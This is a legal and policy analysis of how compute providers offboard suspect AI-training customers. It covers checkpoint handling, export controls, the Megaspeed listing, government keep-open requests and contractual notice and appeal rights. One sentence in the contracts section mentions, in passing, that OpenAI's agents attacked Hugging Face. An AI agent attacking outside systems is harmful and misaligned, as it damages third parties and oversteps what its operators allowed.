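3. **Pause the run.** It checks that a recent checkpoint exists on storage that will survive, and turns off any software that would restart the run automatically. It also keeps the servers out of use by other tenants.
4. **Revoke access.** It cancels passwords, encryption keys, remote connections and the accounts that let one program log in to another. A customer of this size may have hundreds of these. The customer should still have a named person to contact.
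5. **Decide on data and checkpoints.** It chooses what to return, hold or delete, and puts the reasons in writing.
6. **Wind down.** It sends the formal notice that ends the contract, settles the final bill and arranges any period for retrieving data. If the customer resells computing power, its own users need a date too.
7. **Delete.** Once the retrieval period and any legal hold have ended, it erases the remaining files and backups, wipes the servers' disks and confirms this to the customer.
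8. **Record.** It keeps a file of what happened, who decided it and what it returned or destroyed. The EAR generally require companies to keep records of controlled transactions for five years.

The neocloud can still reverse the first four steps. If the missing share register arrives during the pause, the neocloud can restore access and let the run continue from its checkpoint. It should therefore not start step five until it has decided that the customer is not coming back.

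Two situations change the order. During an attack, the provider blocks the machines' internet access before it collects evidence. If US sanctions apply, it stops service first and may need a licence before it returns anything.

The provider needs to time a shutdown carefully even when the customer cooperates. The *Agaram 2.5B* team copied its final checkpoint to its own machine at 07:48, and by 07:51 the rented server was no longer on the provider's list. The team had planned its exit, but a customer with a bigger model or a slower connection could easily run out of time. Before deleting anything, the provider should ask the customer to confirm that its copy works.

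### Returning, holding or deleting a partly trained model

The hardest decision in offboarding is whether the neocloud should return the customer's checkpoint. Returning it lets the customer continue the same run at another provider, but withholding it may deprive an honest company of its most valuable asset.

#### What withholding a checkpoint achieves

If the neocloud ends the contract on day 45, the company needs another 45 days on 1,024 H100s to finish training with the checkpoint, at a cost of about $3.3 million. Without the checkpoint, it has to start again, which takes 90 days and costs $6.6 million. Withholding the checkpoint delays the model by 45 days and adds $3.3 million to its cost. Withholding it on day 85 would add about $6.3 million and almost three months.

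Withholding the checkpoint is a serious burden for an honest start-up but may only inconvenience a well-funded government laboratory. It also works only if the customer has no other copy. During its run, the *Agaram 2.5B* team copied the newest checkpoint to its own machine about every two hours. That checkpoint was only about 33 GB, but a customer with a larger model has even more reason to keep a copy. A provider can check its network records for large outgoing transfers before relying on this measure.

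Returning only the weights, without the optimiser state, would not make a dangerous model safe, because the customer could still run it and could probably resume training with some loss of efficiency. As a compromise, the provider could return the code and training data and hold back the checkpoints, but it would have to tell the files apart, which is hard if the customer has encrypted them.

Deletion is rarely a good first response. It can't be undone if the suspicion proves wrong, and it destroys material that investigators may want. Storage is also cheap. At two cents per gigabyte a month, a 923 GB checkpoint costs less than $20 a month to keep.

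#### Export controls and sanctions

US export rules no longer have a classification specifically for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule, a 2025 regulation that BIS never enforced, had created one, but Morrison Foerster note that the November 2026 rule removes that classification. The remote-access rule controls chips, so if the customer turns out to have a Chinese parent company, the neocloud may need a licence to continue the run but apparently not to hand over the weights.

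Other restrictions remain. If the customer is on the Entity List, files stored in the United States could count as controlled software or technology. A US provider that returned a model it knew to be for military intelligence could also be unlawfully supporting the training. In either case, the provider should hold the files and ask BIS.

#### Property and evidence

Cloud contracts normally let the customer keep ownership of whatever it stores. It is less clear what kind of property model weights are, because courts have not settled whether copyright protects numbers that a computer has calculated. The customer can usually treat the weights as a trade secret and sue a provider that uses or discloses them.

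A provider should be especially careful about withholding a checkpoint until the customer pays its bill. In *Your Response v Datateam Business Media* (2014), England's Court of Appeal ruled that a company managing a client's database had no automatic right to withhold it until the client paid. A contract can give the provider such a right, so the case matters most to providers whose contracts do not mention one.

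A provider that stops service may still have to preserve the customer's data as evidence. A US company that expects a lawsuit or an investigation generally has to preserve relevant material, and destroying it to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. Federal agencies can also require many cloud companies to preserve a customer's records for 90 days, renewable once, while they seek a court order. These duties don't necessarily prevent the provider from giving the customer a copy, so in an ordinary dispute it can satisfy both sides by keeping one copy and returning another. This does not work if the model itself is dangerous.

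#### The EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to switch providers. The contract must let the customer leave with no more than two months' notice and normally allow up to 30 days for the move. After that, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data, and the provider must then erase it. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching.

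A checkpoint would probably count as data that the customer can take with it, since the customer produced it by using the service. The Act may not cover every high-compute contract, however, because it defines a cloud service in terms of a shared pool of computing resources that customers can obtain quickly and with little effort. An hourly rental fits this definition well, but a five-year lease of a cluster built for one customer may not.

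These rights also seem to depend on the customer deciding to leave. The Act describes a customer who gives notice and chooses a new provider, and it does not clearly apply the same process when a provider ends the contract after a failed check. A customer who received a termination notice could try to give its own switching notice straight away, but it is unclear whether that would work if the termination were immediate.

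Two other European rules apply regardless of who ends the contract. The Data Act presumes a term to be unfair if one company imposed it on another and it prevents the other company from getting a copy of its data within a reasonable time after termination. The provider can try to rebut this presumption, and the rule does not cover terms that the two sides actually negotiated. EU data protection law requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to return or delete that data when the service ends, as the customer chooses. This requirement clearly covers personal data in a training dataset, but lawyers disagree about when it covers a model trained on that data.

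Providers' terms may not give a customer that fails due diligence time to retrieve its data. Amazon Web Services' standard agreement has for years given customers 30 days after termination to retrieve their content, but not when Amazon ends the contract because of the customer's breach. A failed check could easily count as a breach, so a high-compute customer should negotiate this point before signing.

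#### A default for each case

The following defaults assume that the customer has asked for its checkpoints and that no court or agency has ordered otherwise.

| Situation | Default for the checkpoints |
|---|---|
| The provider cannot confirm ownership, or the customer will not name its investor | Return them to an authorised officer of the company, unless there are signs of a sanctioned owner |
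| The customer lied about who it was or what it wanted | Hold them for a short, fixed period while finding out what the lie concealed |
| The ultimate parent is in China, with no sign of a forbidden use | Return them after taking legal advice |
| The customer is on the Entity List | Hold them and ask BIS |
| The customer is under US sanctions | Freeze them and apply to the Treasury |
| There is strong evidence of work on weapons or planned attacks | Hold them and contact a government agency |

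In the last case, holding the model does the most to prevent harm, but a private company is also least able to judge the model for itself. An honest customer might agree to let an independent laboratory test it. If the customer refuses and the agency takes no action, the provider will eventually need a court's help, because keeping somebody else's property indefinitely on suspicion is hard to defend.

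### The Megaspeed listing

Several data-centre companies have recently had to end service to a large customer. Megaspeed is a Singapore neocloud that gives Chinese companies remote access to Nvidia chips. US officials have been investigating since 2024 whether it broke export controls, and news reports allege that it diverted chips to China. Megaspeed has said no verifiable evidence supports the reports about its business.

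The Commerce Department announced on 23 November 2026 that it was adding Megaspeed to the Entity List (Revell, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, 2026). *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the rule, under which BIS will normally refuse licences to supply any of the seven companies. BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not state that diversion had occurred. An operator that drops one of these companies should therefore cite the listing as its reason and not accuse the company of smuggling.

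The next day, Malaysia advised data centres not to serve the seven companies. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, the trade ministry said the country's investment agency would send the advice to every operator. The advice goes further than the US listing, which does not itself forbid a Malaysian landlord from renting space to the companies. But it is not an order, and the ministry threatened action only against those who break the law.

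Operators need to read the lists carefully. BIS listed one of the seven, PT Megaspeed International, under Malaysia, although it is Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports the ministry's reply that the company is neither Malaysian nor a data-centre operator or tenant in Malaysia. An operator in Jakarta that searched only for Indonesian entries could have missed it. Operators should also look for subsidiaries that BIS has not named, because the suspended Affiliates Rule could bring some of them under the same restrictions in January.

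Companies stopped doing business with Megaspeed at very different times. Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025. *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) reports that Bridge Data Centres removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian sites in February 2026, after the US investigation began but nine months before the listing. US banks that had lent to Bridge's Malaysian facility then tightened the wording of their loans.

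DayOne, another Singapore operator, waited for the listing before acting. It began contacting its lenders on 24 November and told them it would end its contracts with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, within 90 days, the same period the November rule gives for existing customers. Speedmatrix rented 18 megawatts from DayOne, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) attributes this account to anonymous sources quoted by Bloomberg. Coglianese's *DayOne cuts ties with MegaSpeed after US chip curbs, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says that Reuters could not immediately verify it and that DayOne did not comment.

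DayOne also had commercial reasons to act. It has put a planned US share offering on hold and, according to the same account of its decision, would have to remove every link to Megaspeed before investors would reconsider.

It is less clear whether a third operator, YTL, has stopped serving any of the seven companies since the listing. Tan cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor. In The Star's *YTL Power denies links to Nvidia controversy* (2026), YTL calls reports that it helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue". YTL made that denial three days before the listing, so it doesn't cover anything YTL has done since.

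Unlike the neocloud in the worked example, DayOne supplies space and power, while Speedmatrix runs the servers and has customers of its own. DayOne therefore probably has no checkpoints to return, but ending the lease could disrupt users it does not know. If Speedmatrix removes the servers, the chips could end up with the kind of unauthorised user that BIS is worried about, and an operator that knowingly helped to move them there could itself violate the EAR. Before the 90 days are up, DayOne needs to know what hardware is in the building, who owns it and where it is going.

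## Continuing to serve a suspect customer at a government's request

The data centres that dropped Megaspeed could do so openly because the US government had published its reasons. An agency that is still investigating a customer in secret may instead send the provider a keep-open request, which asks it to continue serving the customer as normal. US law gives banks some protection when they agree to such a request. Compute providers have no equivalent protection, and letting a training run continue can be much more dangerous than keeping a bank account open.

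### Why an agency may want the customer kept

USA Patriot Act Monitor's *When Law Enforcement Requests That a Suspicious Account Remain Open* (2007) describes a typical case. A bank reports suspicious activity and plans to close the account. An agency asks it to wait, because the customer would probably move to an offshore bank that the agency cannot monitor.

Closing the account could also warn the customer. US banks must keep suspicious activity reports secret because a suspect who learns of one may destroy evidence, move money or flee, as Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* (2026) explains.

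The same reasons apply to computing power. If the neocloud in the worked example cut off a customer it suspected of being a front for criminals, the agency would no longer see the customer's payments, logins or use of the chips. The customer might take its latest checkpoint to a provider with weaker checks.

An agency may learn less from a compute provider than from a bank, because the provider cannot normally see the customer's code or data. In two months of monitoring, the agency might learn who pays for the customer's model and who logs in, but very little about what the model can do. The agency would probably need a warrant for the customer's files to find that out.

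### Keep-open requests to US banks

The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) set out the basic procedure in *Requests by Law Enforcement for Financial Institutions to Maintain Accounts* (2007). When law enforcement asks a bank to keep an account open, the bank should ask for a written request. A federal request should come from a supervisory agent or a Justice Department attorney, and a state or local one from a supervisor or a prosecutor's office. The request should state its purpose and last no more than six months, although the requesting agency can send another when it expires.

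The bank may refuse the request. If it agrees, it still has to file suspicious activity reports on the customer. FinCEN recommends that the bank keep the correspondence for at least five years after the request expires. If a bank learns of an investigation in some other way, such as from a subpoena, FinCEN recommends that it notify the investigators before deciding what to do with the account.

This guidance gave banks no immunity, but Congress added some in January 2021, in the U.S. Code's *Safe harbor with respect to keep open directives* (section 5333 of title 31). A federal agency must notify FinCEN before it sends a request, while a state, tribal or local agency needs FinCEN's agreement. Every request must have an end date. Within two business days of sending it, the agency must give FinCEN a copy and report whether the bank has complied.

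A bank that follows the terms of the request is not liable "under this subchapter", which contains most of the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law on reporting suspicious money. Regulators may not penalise the bank under the same subchapter solely for keeping the account open. Title 12 of the U.S. Code has a parallel provision for its chapter on financial records.

The protection does not cover anything the bank did to keep the account open before the date of the request, or anything it does after the end date. Because it applies to only one part of the law, it does not stop a fraud victim from suing the bank, and it gives no immunity from sanctions or the separate criminal laws on money laundering.

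The system for keep-open requests is also unfinished. Congress told the Treasury to issue guidance on what a request must contain, but none appears on the list of steps in FinCEN's *The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)* reports that FinCEN's 2026 budget request still listed a process for receiving and evaluating these requests as something it had to establish.

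### Consent and tipping off in the UK

In the UK, a bank that suspects it is handling the proceeds of crime could commit an offence by moving the money, even to return it to the customer. It therefore reports its suspicion, normally to the National Crime Agency, and waits for consent to move the money.

Section 335 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* gives the agency seven working days to answer, starting on the first working day after the report. If the agency does not reply in that time, the law treats the bank as having consent, and the bank may proceed. If the agency refuses, the bank must wait 31 days, counted from the day it receives the refusal, unless a court extends the period. After that, the bank is also treated as having consent.

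For example, if a bank reports on Monday 7 December 2026, the seven working days end on 16 December. If the agency refuses that day, the 31 days run to 15 January 2027.

Consent lets the agency keep an account active while it watches, but the bank does not have to keep the customer. Consent protects the bank only against the three main money-laundering offences in the Act, so the bank could still be in breach of sanctions.

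Meanwhile the bank must not tip off the customer. Anyone in the "regulated sector", which includes banks and many lawyers, commits an offence if they reveal a report or an investigation when doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation and they know or suspect that it will. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

The Court of Appeal first considered this offence in the case of William Osmond, a solicitor. According to Mishcon de Reya's *R v Osmond* (2026), a fraud investigator telephoned Osmond about a client's £4 million loan, and Osmond rang the client the next day. He argued that the rule should not apply because the information had come from the investigators. The court disagreed because the rule depends on the capacity in which a person receives the information. Osmond, who had also forged a letter, received a nine-month suspended sentence.

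A compute provider is not normally in the regulated sector, so this offence would not apply to it. The Law Society's *Tipping off and prejudicing an investigation* describes a separate offence of prejudicing an investigation, which can apply to companies outside the regulated sector. It covers financial investigations, such as those into money laundering, but not an inquiry into a dangerous model as such.

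Any business can use the consent procedure. If a British neocloud suspected that the customer's $6.6 million came from fraud, it could report its suspicion and ask for consent to take the payment. Consent would cover the payment but would not make it lawful to supply the chips if another law forbade it.

### Can a government order a provider to continue?

No US law appears to give agencies a general power to order a compute provider to keep a suspect as a customer. They have several narrower powers:

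- They can make a provider preserve a customer's records, as described earlier, but this does not oblige it to keep the chips running.
- With a warrant they can obtain the customer's files, and a court can forbid the provider to reveal the warrant.
- With a wiretap order they can require technical help in intercepting communications.

A prosecutor might also try the All Writs Act, an 18th-century law that lets federal courts issue orders in support of their other powers. In *United States v New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court used it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled, partly because helping put little burden on the company. A judge might extend this to make a cloud provider keep serving a suspect, but forcing a company to supply the means of a suspected crime would go much further than forcing it to help record phone numbers.

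The UK has a broader power. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can issue a national security notice requiring a telecommunications operator to provide services in support of the intelligence agencies. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the operator must not reveal it without permission. The Act defines operators widely enough that some cloud companies probably qualify. It is uncertain whether a minister could use a notice to keep a suspect's training run going, and because notices are secret, outsiders would be unlikely to hear of it.

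In most cases, a provider is free to refuse a keep-open request. It should ask which legal power the agency is using, since officials may make a request sound like an order.

### Licences, permissions and informal assurances

If the law forbids the service, the provider needs permission from the agency that administers that law. The police cannot waive export controls or sanctions.

For export controls, that agency is BIS. It can license service that would otherwise breach the remote-access rule and work that the restrictions on weapons and military intelligence would otherwise forbid. A licence covers only the activity it describes and does not excuse what the provider did earlier. BIS's procedures allow up to 90 days to decide an application, so a 60-day request to keep serving the customer could expire before the licence arrives. The agency making the request should therefore ask BIS to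 expedite the application.

BIS can also give a company narrower permission to keep using illegally exported chips, which General Prohibition 10 would otherwise forbid. The company can ask for this once somebody has disclosed the illegal export to BIS. The permission does not excuse the original violation or replace any licence the company needs.

For sanctions, the provider needs a licence from the Treasury. (The immunity that sanctions law gives to companies that obey its orders is a separate matter, covered under liability.)

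A keep-open request can create the need for a licence. Suppose an FBI agent tells the neocloud that its customer is probably training a model for Chinese military intelligence. Until then, the neocloud's only evidence was an unexplained holding company. The agent's warning gives it knowledge in the EAR's sense, so it may break the law if it keeps serving the customer without a licence.

#### Is an informal request enough?

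A provider that relies on an informal request by phone or email has little protection. The banks' safe harbour covers only financial institutions. US courts sometimes excuse a defendant who reasonably relied on an official's assurance that an act was legal, but the official generally needs authority over the law in question, and an FBI agent has no authority over export licences. This is also a criminal defence, so it may not help against a civil penalty from BIS or a lawsuit from a victim.

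Such assurances can give a company little protection against lawsuits. After the attacks of September 2001, several US telephone companies helped the National Security Agency collect communications without court orders, relying on the government's written assurances that the programme was lawful. Customers filed dozens of lawsuits when the programme became public. Congress gave the companies immunity in 2008, but they could not have counted on that when they agreed to help.

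A request from a government outside the United States does not replace a BIS licence. A data centre in Johor would still need one to keep serving a Chinese customer above the 12 million TPP threshold, even if the Malaysian police asked it to continue. BIS has warned that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule, and that it may respond with import restrictions or tighter controls on chip exports to them.

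### A hard case: 60 more days

On day 45 of the 90-day run in the worked example, the neocloud begins to suspect that the model is meant for attacks on hospitals. It tells an agency, which asks it to keep serving the customer for 60 more days so that the agency can identify the people behind the company. At full speed, the customer would have the finished model in 45 days, 15 days before the request expired.

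A lower cap would change this. The full run takes 1,024 × 90 = 92,160 chip-days, and the customer has used half of them. If the work divides evenly, the position after 60 more days would be:

| Chips during the request | Chip-days added | Share of the run completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 46,080 (finished after 45 days) | 100% |
| 700 | 42,000 | 96% |
| 256 | 15,360 | 67% |
| 128 | 7,680 | 58% |

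A cap of 700 chips would keep the customer under the BIS threshold but would barely delay the model. A cap of 128 would delay it a great deal, but a customer that suddenly lost seven-eighths of its chips would know something was wrong. The neocloud could give a true reason for the cap if the customer's ownership was still in question and the contract allowed a cap. It should not invent a two-month hardware fault. An hour's interruption would be less noticeable, since large training runs often stop, and would at least give the neocloud time to speak to the agency.

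#### Why a bank account is different

When a bank keeps an account open, each payment adds to the evidence and may identify another suspect. The harm usually grows with the payments, and investigators can sometimes recover the money. A fraudster may still find new victims during those six months, but closing the account at the end prevents most of the harm that closing it at the start would have prevented.

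A training run is different because most of the danger may come from the finished model. Once the customer has copied it, the provider cannot get it back.

The comparison can be made more exact. Let:

- *r* be the share of the harm that stopping now would prevent
- *s* be the share that stopping at the end of the request would still prevent
- *a* be the chance that the agency uses the extra time to stop the customer completely

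Stopping now prevents a fraction *r* of the harm. Continuing to serve the customer prevents all of it if the agency succeeds, which has probability *a*, and a fraction *s* if the agency fails. On average, continuing prevents *a* + (1 − *a*)*s* of the harm, which is more than stopping prevents when *a* > (*r* − *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*).

| Invented case | *r* | *s* | Chance of success the agency needs |
|---|---|---|---|
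| Bank account, where waiting costs little | 50% | 50% | Anything above zero |
| Training run that finishes during the request | 50% | 0% | More than 50% |
| Training run with a low cap | 50% | 40% | More than 17% |
| Training run that could easily move elsewhere | 5% | 0% | More than 5% |

The last row shows the best argument for agreeing to such a request. If another provider would take the customer right away, cutting it off achieves little, and even a small chance of an arrest may be worth more. The formula also leaves out the harm that stopping would do to an innocent customer, which is another reason to continue.

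The neocloud will have to rely on the agency's estimate of *a*, and investigators may be too optimistic about their own case. It should ask them what they expect to learn in the time and whether they have applied for a warrant. If the suspected harm is mass death, the neocloud should stop the run and preserve the checkpoints for the agency rather than rely on such an estimate.

If the customer is already attacking someone, the provider should likewise block the attack at once, even if the agency would like to keep observing.

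### Minimum terms for a request

No law sets the terms on which an agency may ask a compute provider to keep serving a suspect customer, so everything in the middle column below is a proposal. The right-hand column gives the nearest existing rule for US banks, which does not bind compute providers.

| Term | Proposal for compute providers | Existing rule for US banks |
|---|---|---|
| Form | In writing, naming the accounts and the purpose | FinCEN advises banks to get a written request that states its purpose |
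| Official | A named supervisor or prosecutor, whom the provider calls back on a published number | A supervisor or government attorney should issue the request |
| End date | 14 days, renewable only with fresh reasons | The law requires an end date, and guidance sets a limit of six months, renewable |
| Capacity cap | No additional chips, and fewer where possible | None |
| Stopping point | A total of chip-hours at which service stops, whatever the date | None |
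| Right to stop | The provider may refuse, or stop early to protect others | The bank decides whether to keep the account |
| Legal protection | Any licence must arrive before otherwise unlawful service continues, and a new law should cover civil claims | Safe harbour under parts of financial law only |
| Oversight | A copy goes to a second agency within two working days | A copy goes to FinCEN within two business days |

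The end date has to be much earlier than a bank's because a run can advance quickly. In 14 days at full speed, the customer in the example would complete another 16% of its run.

The total compute the customer has used when service stops matters more than the date. Suppose the neocloud and the agency agree to stop at 60% of the order, or about 1.33 million chip-hours. From day 45, the customer would reach this limit after nine more days on 1,024 chips or 72 more days on 128. The agency could then choose whether to observe the run for longer by slowing it down.

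A model may not be harmless at 60% of its training, because it may already have many of the finished model's abilities, and the customer can copy each checkpoint during the run. The provider should set a low limit on how much training it allows, watch for large outgoing transfers, and stop the run if it sees one.

A provider can insist on most of these terms today by refusing to continue without them. It cannot get protection from civil claims this way, because an agency generally has no power to cancel a victim's right to sue. That protection would require legislation, and Congress could start from the banks' safe harbour. The new statute would need to name the laws it covered, since a copy limited to the Bank Secrecy Act would not help a neocloud.

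Until then, the general counsel should handle any request with a very small group of colleagues. Sales staff need to know only that they cannot offer the customer more chips. If the provider learns of an investigation from a subpoena, it can also follow FinCEN's advice and contact the investigators before cutting the customer off. It should set a short deadline for their answer, such as two days, so that it does not keep serving the customer indefinitely while it waits.

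### Secrecy, abuse and privacy

If the request is secret, the customer can't correct a mistake, even though an honest company might be able to explain a strange payment in five minutes. But the provider can often keep asking ordinary questions without mentioning the investigation. US regulators took a similar view of banks in September 2026, when they confirmed that a bank may discuss suspicious activity with a customer without revealing that it has filed a report. The provider should clear its questions with the agency first. The rules on notice determine whether it can withhold its reasons when it acts.

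People outside the investigation may also be harmed. If the customer's model later helps to attack a hospital, the hospital will want to know why the provider and the government watched the training without stopping it. No procedure fully resolves this problem, but a cap and a stopping point reduce the danger, and a written record would at least let a court or legislature judge the decision afterwards.

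An agency could also abuse these requests. It might renew one every two weeks for a year because monitoring a customer is easier than building a case, or use one to monitor a company that has annoyed the government. British courts have put some limits on comparable powers. New Law Journal's *Proceeds of Crime* (2007) reports a ruling that the agency then responsible for consent could not withhold it from a bank without good reason and had to keep each case under review.

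Judges may be slow to help, however. According to *Money laundering*, an article on a later case, the Court of Appeal held that courts should not intervene during the seven-day and 31-day periods. A 14-day request to a compute provider could end before any judge looked at it, so a second agency should receive a copy from the start and have the power to end the request. A limit on renewals, such as 60 days in total without a court's approval, would also help.

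A provider that treats a government request to continue service as permission to search puts customers' privacy at risk. A US company that opens a customer's files because the police asked it to may be acting for the government, so the constitutional limits on searches can apply. Federal law also generally forbids cloud companies from handing over the contents of customers' files without a warrant or other legal process, except in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury.

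A keep-open request should therefore cover only continued service. Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators might get high-level usage data on request, while more detailed records stay confidential unless enforcement or legal proceedings require them. They note that data protection law such as the EU's restricts the use of information about individuals more than information about companies. A corporate account's chip-hours are therefore less sensitive than staff logins, and both are much less sensitive than the training data, which may contain personal details of people who have never heard of the customer.

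## Notice, reasons and appeal

Outside a secret investigation, a provider is usually free to tell a customer why it has lost access to chips, but few customers have a right to an explanation. A rejected applicant has no contract to rely on, and no general law in the United States or the UK requires a provider to explain why it declined a business customer. A suspended customer's right to an explanation depends mainly on its contract.

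### What the contracts promise

The table compares the standard terms of Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), with those of Google Cloud and the neocloud CoreWeave (*Terms of Service*, 2022). It also includes the *Master Services Agreements* that two large customers, OpenAI and Meta, each negotiated with CoreWeave.

| Contract and version | Grounds for suspension | Notice | Chance to cure | Review |
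|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, 1 June 2026 | Security risk, possible fraud or liability, material breach, non-payment, insolvency | Suspension "immediately upon notice" | 30 days before termination, unless the problem cannot be fixed | None in the suspension and termination clauses |
| Google Cloud, undated, apparently before October 2025 | Forbidden use, late payment, security, legal need, breach of restrictions | A request to fix a forbidden use; none in urgent cases | 24 hours before suspension for forbidden use, 30 days before termination | None in these clauses, but Google runs an appeal process |
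| CoreWeave standard terms, 30 June 2022 | Use that "materially violates" the terms, non-payment | Written notice to cancel an order; suspension can come first | None for reserved capacity | None for suspension |
| CoreWeave with OpenAI, filed 2025 | Legal orders, binding regulatory demands, agreed outages, events beyond CoreWeave's control, non-payment | Immediate, with the relevant information | Yes, but the public copy omits the number of days | Help in challenging a legal order |
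| CoreWeave with Meta, filed 2025 | Emergency maintenance, network security, government demands, non-payment | "As soon as possible" for a government demand, where lawful | Yes, but the public copy omits the number of days | Time to seek a court remedy before a government-ordered suspension |

None of these suspension clauses mentions a failed identity check, so a provider would have to rely on a broader ground. This is easiest for AWS, which can suspend a customer whose use "could be fraudulent" or could expose AWS to liability. AWS can also end any account without a reason on 30 days' notice, or immediately to comply with government "requests", so an agency would not need a formal order. A later version of AWS's terms, dated 14 August 2026, still allows immediate suspension for a material breach, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*.

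Google reduced its customers' protection in September 2026, when it gained the right to terminate at once if it reasonably decides that a customer's breach is "incapable of being cured", according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to contracts. A lie about ownership might qualify, since telling the truth later does not undo it. Google has issued at least six versions of its terms this year, the latest dated 12 October, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, so a customer that receives a notice should keep a copy of the version in force at the time.

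Cancellation can also be expensive under CoreWeave's standard terms. CoreWeave refunds the unused part of a prepaid order but retroactively charges its on-demand rate for the capacity already committed. If the neocloud in the worked example used the same clause and its on-demand rate was $3.53 per chip-hour instead of the contract price of $3, the customer would pay about $586,000 more for the 1.1 million chip-hours up to day 45.

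CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI goes to the other extreme and does not let CoreWeave terminate for unlawful use or breaches of the acceptable-use policy. Its only remedy for such use is to have OpenAI cover third-party claims. If OpenAI's agents attacked somebody from a CoreWeave data centre, as they attacked Hugging Face in July, CoreWeave would apparently need a legal order or a binding regulatory demand before it could suspend the service. Even a general ban in export law is not clearly one of the permitted grounds, because it is not an order addressed to CoreWeave. A court would probably not make CoreWeave break the law, but a provider should not sign a contract that leaves this in doubt.

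Meta accepted weaker protection, letting CoreWeave limit Meta's service in its "sole discretion" to protect the network. Meta also promises that it has identified itself accurately, so a false identity would be a breach of contract. A similar promise about beneficial owners would give a neocloud clear grounds to act if a customer answered falsely.

### How Google's appeal works in practice

A customer whose project has been suspended by Google can appeal through Google's online console. The company's *Policy violations FAQ* says a team member will reply "within two business days", but does not guarantee that this person had no part in the original decision.

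Some customers have waited much longer for a reply to an appeal. In *No response to an appeal for a suspension of project*, Khaled_m (2025) had heard nothing after eight days. A Google community manager, citing reports from other users, replied that complex cases could take two to four weeks. *Paid project suspended ~3.5 weeks, appeal unanswered* (2026) describes an individual doing personal research who was still waiting after three and a half weeks. *Gemini Access Blocked for “Policy Violation”* reports that another user could not buy the support plan needed to chase an appeal, probably because the account did not belong to an organisation.

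People rarely post on a forum about an appeal that went smoothly, so these cases don't show how long a typical appeal takes. Unlike these customers, Railway, which is much larger, regained access to its account within minutes. For the 1,024-chip cluster in the worked example, a wait of two to four weeks would mean $1.03 million to $2.06 million of idle time.

A suspended customer also cannot wait indefinitely. According to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, Google marks a project for deletion after nine months of suspension. It deletes the whole project about 30 days later, but it deletes some stored files, which could include the customer's checkpoints, much sooner.

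### Does European law give a right to reasons?

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies, which store information for their customers, to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they suspend or terminate a customer's service on certain grounds. The statement must set out the facts, the legal or contractual basis, any use of automated tools and the ways to seek redress. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, list cloud computing as an example of hosting.

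A cloud customer could therefore benefit, but only if the provider acted because "information provided by the recipient" was illegal or broke its terms. The Act defines hosting as storing information provided by a customer at the customer's request. Together, these provisions suggest that Article 17 covers what the customer stores, such as training data or malicious software. The customer in the worked example sent the neocloud its lawyer's letter for an ownership check, not for hosting.

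A customer could argue for a wider reading, because Article 17 itself does not require the information to be hosted. A false ownership form would then also count as information that breaks the provider's terms. The argument is weaker when the customer has supplied nothing, since a missing share register is not information. A company that the provider turned away could not use this argument, because the Act protects people who use a service.

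Article 17 therefore probably does not cover most verification failures. It more clearly covers a customer cut off because of stolen data on its servers, and may cover some cases where the provider objects to what a model does. A careful provider would send the statement in all these cases, since it needs written reasons for its own records anyway.

The Act's internal complaint system is even less likely to apply, because it covers only online platforms, meaning hosts that spread their users' information to the public. According to the recitals, a cloud service does not do this merely by acting as infrastructure for someone else's website or application, and a rented training cluster is even less like a public platform. Where Article 20 does apply, users have six months to challenge a decision free of charge, and the platform may not leave the answer entirely to automated tools.

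The EU's Data Act may also give customers limited protection. It presumes that contract terms are unfair if they allow termination at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds, but this rule concerns terms about data, so it may not cover the supply of chips. The Act also gives customers a right to switch providers, but CoreWeave's *EU Data Act Addendum* keeps departing customers liable for all the fees in their orders.

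EU data protection law gives individuals some rights when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. When a provider relies on such a decision to carry out a contract, the individual can ask for a person to review it. This could help a researcher who rents chips in her own name, but not a company.

### What banks must tell their customers

Banking law offers two recent models, though neither applies to compute providers.

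The UK rule is in the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025. For open-ended contracts made from 28 April 2026, a bank or other payment company that closes an account must normally give at least 90 days' notice, up from two months. It must also explain its reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them and tell the customer how to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Larger businesses can generally agree to do without these protections.

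The bank can act sooner than 90 days if it cannot complete the customer checks that money-laundering law requires, or if it reasonably believes that the account is connected with serious crime. It also does not have to explain its decision if doing so would be unlawful, for example because it would tip off a suspect. A customer that fails due diligence may therefore lose the notice period altogether.

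The exception for incomplete checks makes sense for banks because the law obliges them to end the relationship. Most compute providers have no such duty, so they have less reason to withhold notice. But 90 days' notice would be far too long for them, because the order in the worked example lasts only 90 days and a suspect customer could finish its model before the notice expired. The duty to explain is a better rule for providers to copy than the notice period.

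The American model is President Trump's executive order of August 2025, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. It said banks should decide whom to serve by assessing each customer's risk individually and objectively, and should not refuse people for their political or religious views or their lawful business. It told regulators to stop treating damage to a bank's reputation as a reason to avoid a customer, and to look for banks that had acted unlawfully. It did not give customers a notice period, a right to reasons or an appeal.

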